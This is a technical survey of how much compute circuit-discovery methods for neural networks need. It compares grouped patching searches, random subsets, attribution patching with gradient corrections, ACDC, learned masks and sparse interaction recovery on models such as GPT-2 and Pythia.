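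Hadad and colleagues also use small "blocking sets", which are sets of components that break the behaviour when patched together. A redundant pair is a blocking set of two. Under monotonicity, any circuit that works must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so these sets give a minimum circuit size. If a working circuit is no larger than this minimum, no smaller one exists. They tested sets of up to three components in small image classifiers, and some of their circuits matched the minimum. Testing every set of up to three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require nearly 500,000 tests.

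### Why every guarantee needs assumptions

No check can find every important set in every possible model without testing almost every subset of components. Suppose that patching has no effect except on one unknown subset. A query on any other subset returns zero and rules out only that subset. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, since every result is zero until the search tries the right subset. With n components there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the worst case needs about 2ⁿ queries. That is 256 for eight components and about 2 × 10⁴³ for GPT-2 small's heads.

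In this extreme case, patching one extra component would make the effect disappear. If patching more components never reduces an effect, the binary searches described above find a single set of r components in roughly r log₂ n queries. But finding all the sets can still take exponentially many queries. For example, suppose that patching more than half of the components always has an effect, patching fewer than half never does, and patching exactly half sometimes does. The researcher then has to test every set of exactly half the components, because the result for one can't be inferred from the others. There are 70 such sets for eight components and about 1.5 × 10⁴² for 144 heads. To keep the number of queries practical, a search therefore also has to assume that only a few small sets matter.

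These counts assume that a researcher can only query the model, but a researcher can also read its weights. Even so, there is evidence that the number of queries is not the only difficulty. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that explaining cognition through its underlying circuits is computationally hard even without many of the practical obstacles, and that approximating the answer is also hard.

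Some weaker goals need few evaluations. According to Hadad and colleagues, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) showed that binary search can find a "quasi-minimal" circuit among n components in a number of evaluations proportional to log n. The full model reproduces the behaviour and an empty circuit doesn't, so if we remove components in a fixed order, the behaviour must break at some point. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point without requiring monotonicity, and takes about 16 evaluations for GPT-2 small's neurons. The resulting circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks the behaviour, but all the others may be unnecessary.

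## Measured costs compared with exhaustive patching, random subsets and gradients

Most of the query counts so far come from formulas and invented examples. Kramár and colleagues measured the compute needed in trained models, comparing Blocks and Hierarchical with patching every component, patching random subsets, and attribution patching. Attribution patching clearly needed the least compute. Their benchmark dates from 2024, and coarse-to-fine search now also competes with newer methods, although the studies of those methods define success differently.

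### The Pythia benchmark

The experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, in four sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues tested neurons and attention components separately because they expected the two kinds to have effects of different sizes.

The comparison used three single prompt pairs. The Barcelona and Beijing prompts tested neurons, and a sentence about Michael giving Jessica a drink tested attention components. The third pair, two unrelated fragments of text, tested whether the results depended on carefully matched prompts. The comparison also used two larger test sets, the 120 pairs for indirect object identification and the 100 pairs about "a" and "an".

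For each number K, the methods are compared by how many forward passes they need to find and verify the K components with the largest individual effects. This count includes the passes used for a method's estimates, plus one pass for each component patched while going down its ranking until all K have been found. Suppose a method uses 200 passes for estimates and the last of the top ten components is 50th in its ranking. Finding the top ten then takes 250 passes, whereas a perfect ranking that required no passes to produce would take ten.

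For each K, the number of passes a method needs to find the top K components is divided by K, the number a perfect ranking would need. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios across all values of K, with weights of 1/K so that each order of magnitude of K has about the same influence. For example, suppose a method needs 100 passes for the top component, 200 for the top ten and 400 for the top 100. The ratios are 100, 20 and 4, and their geometric mean is 20. Methods that use many passes before they find their first component get worse scores.

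Blocks, Hierarchical and random subsets have settings to tune, such as block size and number of levels. For each method, Kramár and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest summary cost. Calculating that cost requires knowing the true effects, so a researcher with a new problem couldn't tune the methods this way and would probably see somewhat higher costs. Attribution patching has no settings to tune, so the comparison, if anything, favours the other methods.

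### How the methods ranked

Attribution patching still came first, with or without the corrections described below, and patching every component in random order came last. Blocks, Hierarchical and random subsets were in between. The paper plots how much compute these three used, but its text doesn't rank them or list the number of passes each took, so it's unclear how much Hierarchical improves on Blocks in practice.

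Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the two unrelated fragments, so its success doesn't seem to depend on closely matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues also repeated the count for the two matched pairs, this time requiring only 90% of the top K components. They concluded that the corrected version of attribution patching had badly underestimated only a small minority of these components.

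The comparison on the two larger test sets included random subsets, attribution patching, and the method described earlier that alternates between patching and verification. It left out Blocks and Hierarchical, whose compute grows in proportion to the number of prompt pairs. Attribution patching again did well.

The benchmark measures only individual effects, and joint effects can be far larger. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in two small Llama models. Masking any one, two or three of four critical neurons only mildly raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Masking all four raised it by up to five or six orders of magnitude. A method could rank all four neurons low and still do well on a benchmark of individual effects.

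### What random subsets estimate

The random-subset method ranks components by ī₊ − ī₋, the same difference between averages that gave the upper bound in the previous section.

To see where its bias comes from, take a component n and let R be the other components in a set. In the pairwise model, a set without n has an effect of I(R), and a set with n has an effect of

I(R) + I(n) + (sum of σ(n, j) over all j in R).

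R has the same distribution in both cases, so the I(R) terms cancel on average. Each other component j is in R with the inclusion probability p, so the expected estimate is

I(n) + p · (sum of σ(n, j) over all other components j).

The second term is the bias.

The estimates are also noisy because every set contains other components. Suppose k components each have an effect of 1, the rest have none, and effects add. After m queries, the standard error of each estimate is about √(k/m) for any p, because a smaller p makes the sets' effects less variable but also puts each component in fewer sets. Since the noise hardly depends on p here, interactions are a likely reason why larger subsets did worse in the benchmark.

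With ten important neurons among GPT-2 small's 36,864 and p = 0.03, 600 random subsets give each neuron's estimate a standard error of about 0.13. Chance alone would rarely push an unimportant neuron's estimate above about 0.7, so the ten should rank at or near the top. Including verification, this takes about 620 passes, compared with at most 227 for Hierarchical and about 1,214 for Blocks. Small effects in the same direction distort the estimates less than they distort a hierarchical search, because subsets with and without neuron n contain almost the same total of these effects.

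Random subsets have a much larger advantage when the researcher wants an average over many prompts, because each query can use a different prompt pair. If the ten effects vary by about half their mean from prompt to prompt, around 750 subsets give the same precision as before. Verifying ten neurons on 120 pairs adds 1,200 passes, for a total of about 1,950. Running Hierarchical on every pair takes up to 27,240 passes. Using only ten pairs at every level except the last lowers this maximum to about 5,600, still nearly three times the total for random subsets. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend random subsets for a distribution of prompts when gradient estimates are unsuitable.

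### Where gradient estimates go wrong

Attribution patching's linear estimate can fail badly for attention. A head uses the softmax function to turn scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. When one token receives almost all the attention, a small change in its score barely changes its weight, so the gradient is close to zero. A patch can change the score by much more, and the estimate can then miss a large effect.

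When only one token's score changes, its softmax weight follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. If the token's log odds are 6 on the clean input, its weight is about 0.998 and the slope of the curve is about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the log odds to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The gradient estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025, or about 0.02, roughly 45 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for later steps. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompts in the largest model, this correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention components.

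The other kind of error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. In the earlier example, the direct effect was 1, the true total effect was 0.05 and the gradient estimate was 0.0025. A correction called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides the sum by one less than the number of layers.

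Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 1. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.0025. The corrected estimate is (1 + 10 × 0.0025)/11, or about 0.093. This is nearly twice the true effect, but the component now ranks high enough for a researcher to verify it.

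GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, so its summary cost is often higher even though it prevents misses. It also helps less when the researcher averages over prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend both corrections for a single pair. For a distribution of prompt pairs, they recommend the attention correction alone for attention components and the plain method for neurons. They tested how well the estimates ranked components, not how accurately they measured effect sizes, so a researcher who needs the size of an effect still has to patch the component.

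Gradients may be unreliable for whole layers or windows of layers. Normal patching is often practical for these units, but not always. Patching each of 48 layers at each of 1,000 tokens takes 48,000 passes for one prompt pair, while Blocks needs about 1,390 if ten of these units matter. Kramár and colleagues recommend Blocks for cases like this because its results are easy to understand, not because of a measured advantage over Hierarchical.

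### Removing connections one at a time

Researchers often want to find the important connections between components as well as the important components. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the model's output and patches one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a threshold, the connection stays patched for the rest of the search. The connections left unpatched at the end form the circuit.

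ACDC handles redundancy differently from individual patching. If two connections can compensate for each other, patching the first has little effect, so ACDC removes it. Patching the second then breaks the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. The search order determines which connection it keeps. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, warn that circuits from automated methods like ACDC can be noisy and can omit components that make the model perform worse.

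The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of connections. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 28,512 connections between heads in different layers, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Testing each connection takes at least one forward pass per prompt pair.

Gradients can estimate the effects of connections too. Kramár and colleagues multiply the change in what the earlier component writes to the residual stream by the gradient of the metric with respect to what the later component reads. One set of forward and backward passes provides both quantities for every component, but each pair needs its own multiplication. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, these multiplications take more compute than calculating the two quantities, even with each MLP block as a single component. The gap grows with the size of the model and is much larger if every neuron is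 a component.

### Discarding heads before patching

Andersen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for path patching, which also tests connections between heads, by first discarding heads that seem unimportant. They use FLAP, a pruning algorithm that scores heads by their weights and activations. FLAP often removed heads that matter only for a particular task, so they added a version that multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. This is similar to attribution patching but uses the size of the weights in place of the gradient. They run path patching only on the heads that either version selects.

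This removed an average of 56% of the heads in two GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. Path patching tests pairs of heads, so removing 56% of the heads removes about 81% of the pairs. The whole procedure needed between 2.45 and 14.87 times less computation than ordinary path patching, with the largest reductions in the larger models.

Averaged over the four models, the faster method found only 52% to 78% of the heads in the ordinary path-patching circuit, depending on the task. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 large, ordinary path patching selected 193 heads and the faster method selected 92. All 92 were in the larger circuit, but they restored 68% of the model's performance, compared with 93% for the larger circuit. Averaged over all tasks and models, the faster method's circuits restored 70% of performance, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching.

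Some of the missing heads may not have been necessary. On a task about completing Python documentation, the new pruning score alone selected a circuit in GPT-2 small that performed better than the path-patching circuit while leaving out more than a quarter of that circuit's heads. Still, like a threshold search, the method can't recover a head it has discarded, and here it discards heads without patching them.

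### Learning a mask for the joint effect

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for the set of at most S components with the largest joint effect. This task differs from the Pythia benchmark because components with small individual effects can belong to the best set. When they patched pairs of components in GPT-2 small, some joint effects were larger than the sum of the individual effects and others were smaller.

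They compared three ways of choosing the set. The top-k method patches each component separately and takes those with the largest effects. The greedy method adds one component at a time, testing all the remaining ones with the current set before each addition. Their own method, like the multi-level masks described earlier, gives each component a mask between 0 and 1, although here 1 means fully patched. Training minimizes

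1/(1 + joint effect) + λ₁ · (sum of the masks) + λ₂ · (sum of mask · (1 − mask)).

The first term rewards a large joint effect, the second favours a small set, and the third pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. Training gradually increases λ₁ and λ₂ and stops when at most S masks are above 0.5.

The table gives run times on one GPU for attention heads, using WinoGender, a set of sentences that tests for gender bias about occupations. The greedy method's times are for selecting 40% of the heads.

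| Model | Heads | Top-k | Greedy | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 72 | 0.18 min | 3.57 min | 0.43 min |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.50 min | 23.03 min | 0.79 min |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 2.76 min | 357.28 min | 1.56 min |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 29.38 min | over 2 days | 3.45 min |

On GPT-2 medium, the learned mask was 1.76 times faster than top-k and 229 times faster than greedy. Greedy is slow because choosing 154 of 384 heads takes about 47,000 evaluations of the dataset, compared with 384 for top-k. Top-k was faster than the learned mask on the two smallest models, but its running time grows with the number of heads, while training a mask takes longer on larger models only because each pass does. For MLP neurons, the learned mask took minutes where the other methods took hours.

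Ranking heads by their individual effects can lose much of the achievable joint effect. On GPT-2 medium, the heads with the largest individual effects (top-k) had 92% of the greedy set's joint effect when each method chose 10% of the heads, and 86% when each chose 40%. The learned mask had about 98% in both cases. On Llama-3.2-1B, the joint effect of the top-k heads was lower at 40% (0.366) than at 10% (0.450). The learned mask reached 2.449 at 40%, but only 0.366 at 10%, less than top-k.

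Yan and colleagues didn't compare their method with a grouped search. A grouped search would probably save little here, because grouping relies on important components being rare, and the study selected between 10% and 40% of the heads. With the learned mask, however, a researcher has to tune the training settings, and gradient descent may not find the best set of heads.

### Recovering interactions from many subsets

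The most thorough way to test a short list of neurons is to try every combination. Shilov and colleagues did this for two further communities of nine neurons each, one for plural endings and one for choosing between "there is" and "there are". Nine neurons have 512 subsets, so testing every subset on 100 prompts takes 51,200 runs, and each additional neuron doubles that number.

For longer lists, sparse recovery is used to look for the important interactions from a much smaller sample of subsets. *SPEX* (2025) uses the Fourier transform for functions of yes/no variables. This transform extends the expansion behind the mirrored tests to products of any number of variables, with x now +1 for a masked item and −1 for an intact one. If most coefficients are close to zero, a suitable choice of subsets can recover the others.

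Redundancy is visible in this expansion. If masking either of two items has no effect but masking both has an effect of 1, the effect is

¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂).

Each item therefore has a coefficient of its own as well as a shared one, even though its individual effect is zero.

The Fourier coefficients also handle noise better than the interactions σ defined earlier. Calculating σ for two components takes four measurements, including the clean run. If each measurement has independent noise of standard deviation s, σ has noise of standard deviation 2s, and each additional component multiplies that by √2. The Fourier transform doesn't amplify noise this way. But *SPEX* does not prove how many runs its method needs, and the algorithm it builds on failed on every problem in the paper until it was modified.

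*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) used a tenth as many runs as SPEX and reproduced the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each item separately.

ProxySPEX masks many subsets of items and fits gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from which items were masked. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones among the same items, so a tree can find one item first and the items it interacts with further down.

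Butler mostly studied interactions between parts of the input, but also applied the method to attention heads on a question-answering task. The method found interactions within and across layers, and using these made it possible to remove more heads than using individual scores. Applying it to patching in general is difficult because Fourier coefficients are averages over all subsets, and most subsets contain about half of the components. A model with half of its neurons corrupted may no longer do the task.

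### Searching a long prompt by paragraph

Coarse-to-fine search can also find which passages of a prompt a model used for its answer. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) measure a sentence's importance by deleting it and recording how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. To save computation, they first delete whole paragraphs, keep the fraction with the largest effects, and then delete single sentences from a shortened prompt containing only those paragraphs.

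Suppose a prompt has ten paragraphs of five sentences, and the search keeps two paragraphs. Testing every sentence takes 50 runs on 49 sentences each, or 2,450 sentences in total. The grouped search takes ten runs on 45 sentences and ten runs on nine, or 540 in total, about 4.5 times fewer. The number of runs falls only from 50 to 20, and the rest of the reduction comes from the shorter prompts. A patching search doesn't benefit from shorter prompts, because every query still runs the model on the full prompt.

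Additivity held well on a question-answering dataset, where the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. This supports using paragraphs to decide where to look, but the search could still miss important text. If two paragraphs state the same fact, deleting either one may change little, and the search could discard both.

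AttriBoT's speed-up of more than 300 times comes from combining grouping with other techniques, so it doesn't show how much grouping saves alone. One of the other techniques replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family. Another reuses stored calculations for the text before the deleted sentence, which saves about half of the computation without changing the result. Patching can similarly reuse calculations for the layers before the patch, since the patch can't affect them. This roughly halves the computation needed to patch components one by one, but it saves little with random groups, which nearly always include a component in the first few layers.

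### When splitting groups is still cheaper

The table compares the compute the methods use on the ten important neurons in GPT-2 small. The figures are calculated rather than measured, and assume that effects add and that the other neurons have no effect. They include verification and count a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | One prompt pair | 120 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every neuron | 36,864 | about 4.4 million |
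| Blocks | about 1,214 | about 146,000 |
| Hierarchical | at most 227 | at most 27,240, or about 5,600 with ten pairs at the early levels |
| Random subsets | about 620 | about 1,950 |
| Attribution patching with a perfect ranking | 14 | 1,680 |

Attribution patching takes the fewest passes when its ranking is good. On a single pair, it takes four passes plus one for each neuron verified, so it needs fewer than Hierarchical as long as all ten important neurons are among its top 220 or so. If one of them is ranked 1,000th, finding all ten takes about 1,004 passes, more than four times as many as Hierarchical. The researcher doesn't know the true ranks in advance, so the choice depends on how likely the gradient is to be badly wrong. Large errors are more likely for saturated attention and for patches that replace whole layers. Splitting groups is also an option when the software can run the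 model but can't calculate gradients, or when there isn't enough memory for a backward pass.

Even without gradients, a grouped search is worthwhile only if there are many components and few of them matter. If a researcher wants the best 10% or more of the components, grouping saves little compute, and a learned mask is better when gradients are available. With many prompt pairs, random subsets usually take less compute than a grouped search, unless a few pairs are enough for the early levels of the search.

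Splitting groups therefore takes the least compute only in a fairly narrow case, when there are one or a few prompt pairs, thousands of components of which few are important, and no gradient that the researcher trusts. The components' effects must also be roughly additive and mostly share a sign. Otherwise the search may use few queries only because it has discarded groups that it should have split.
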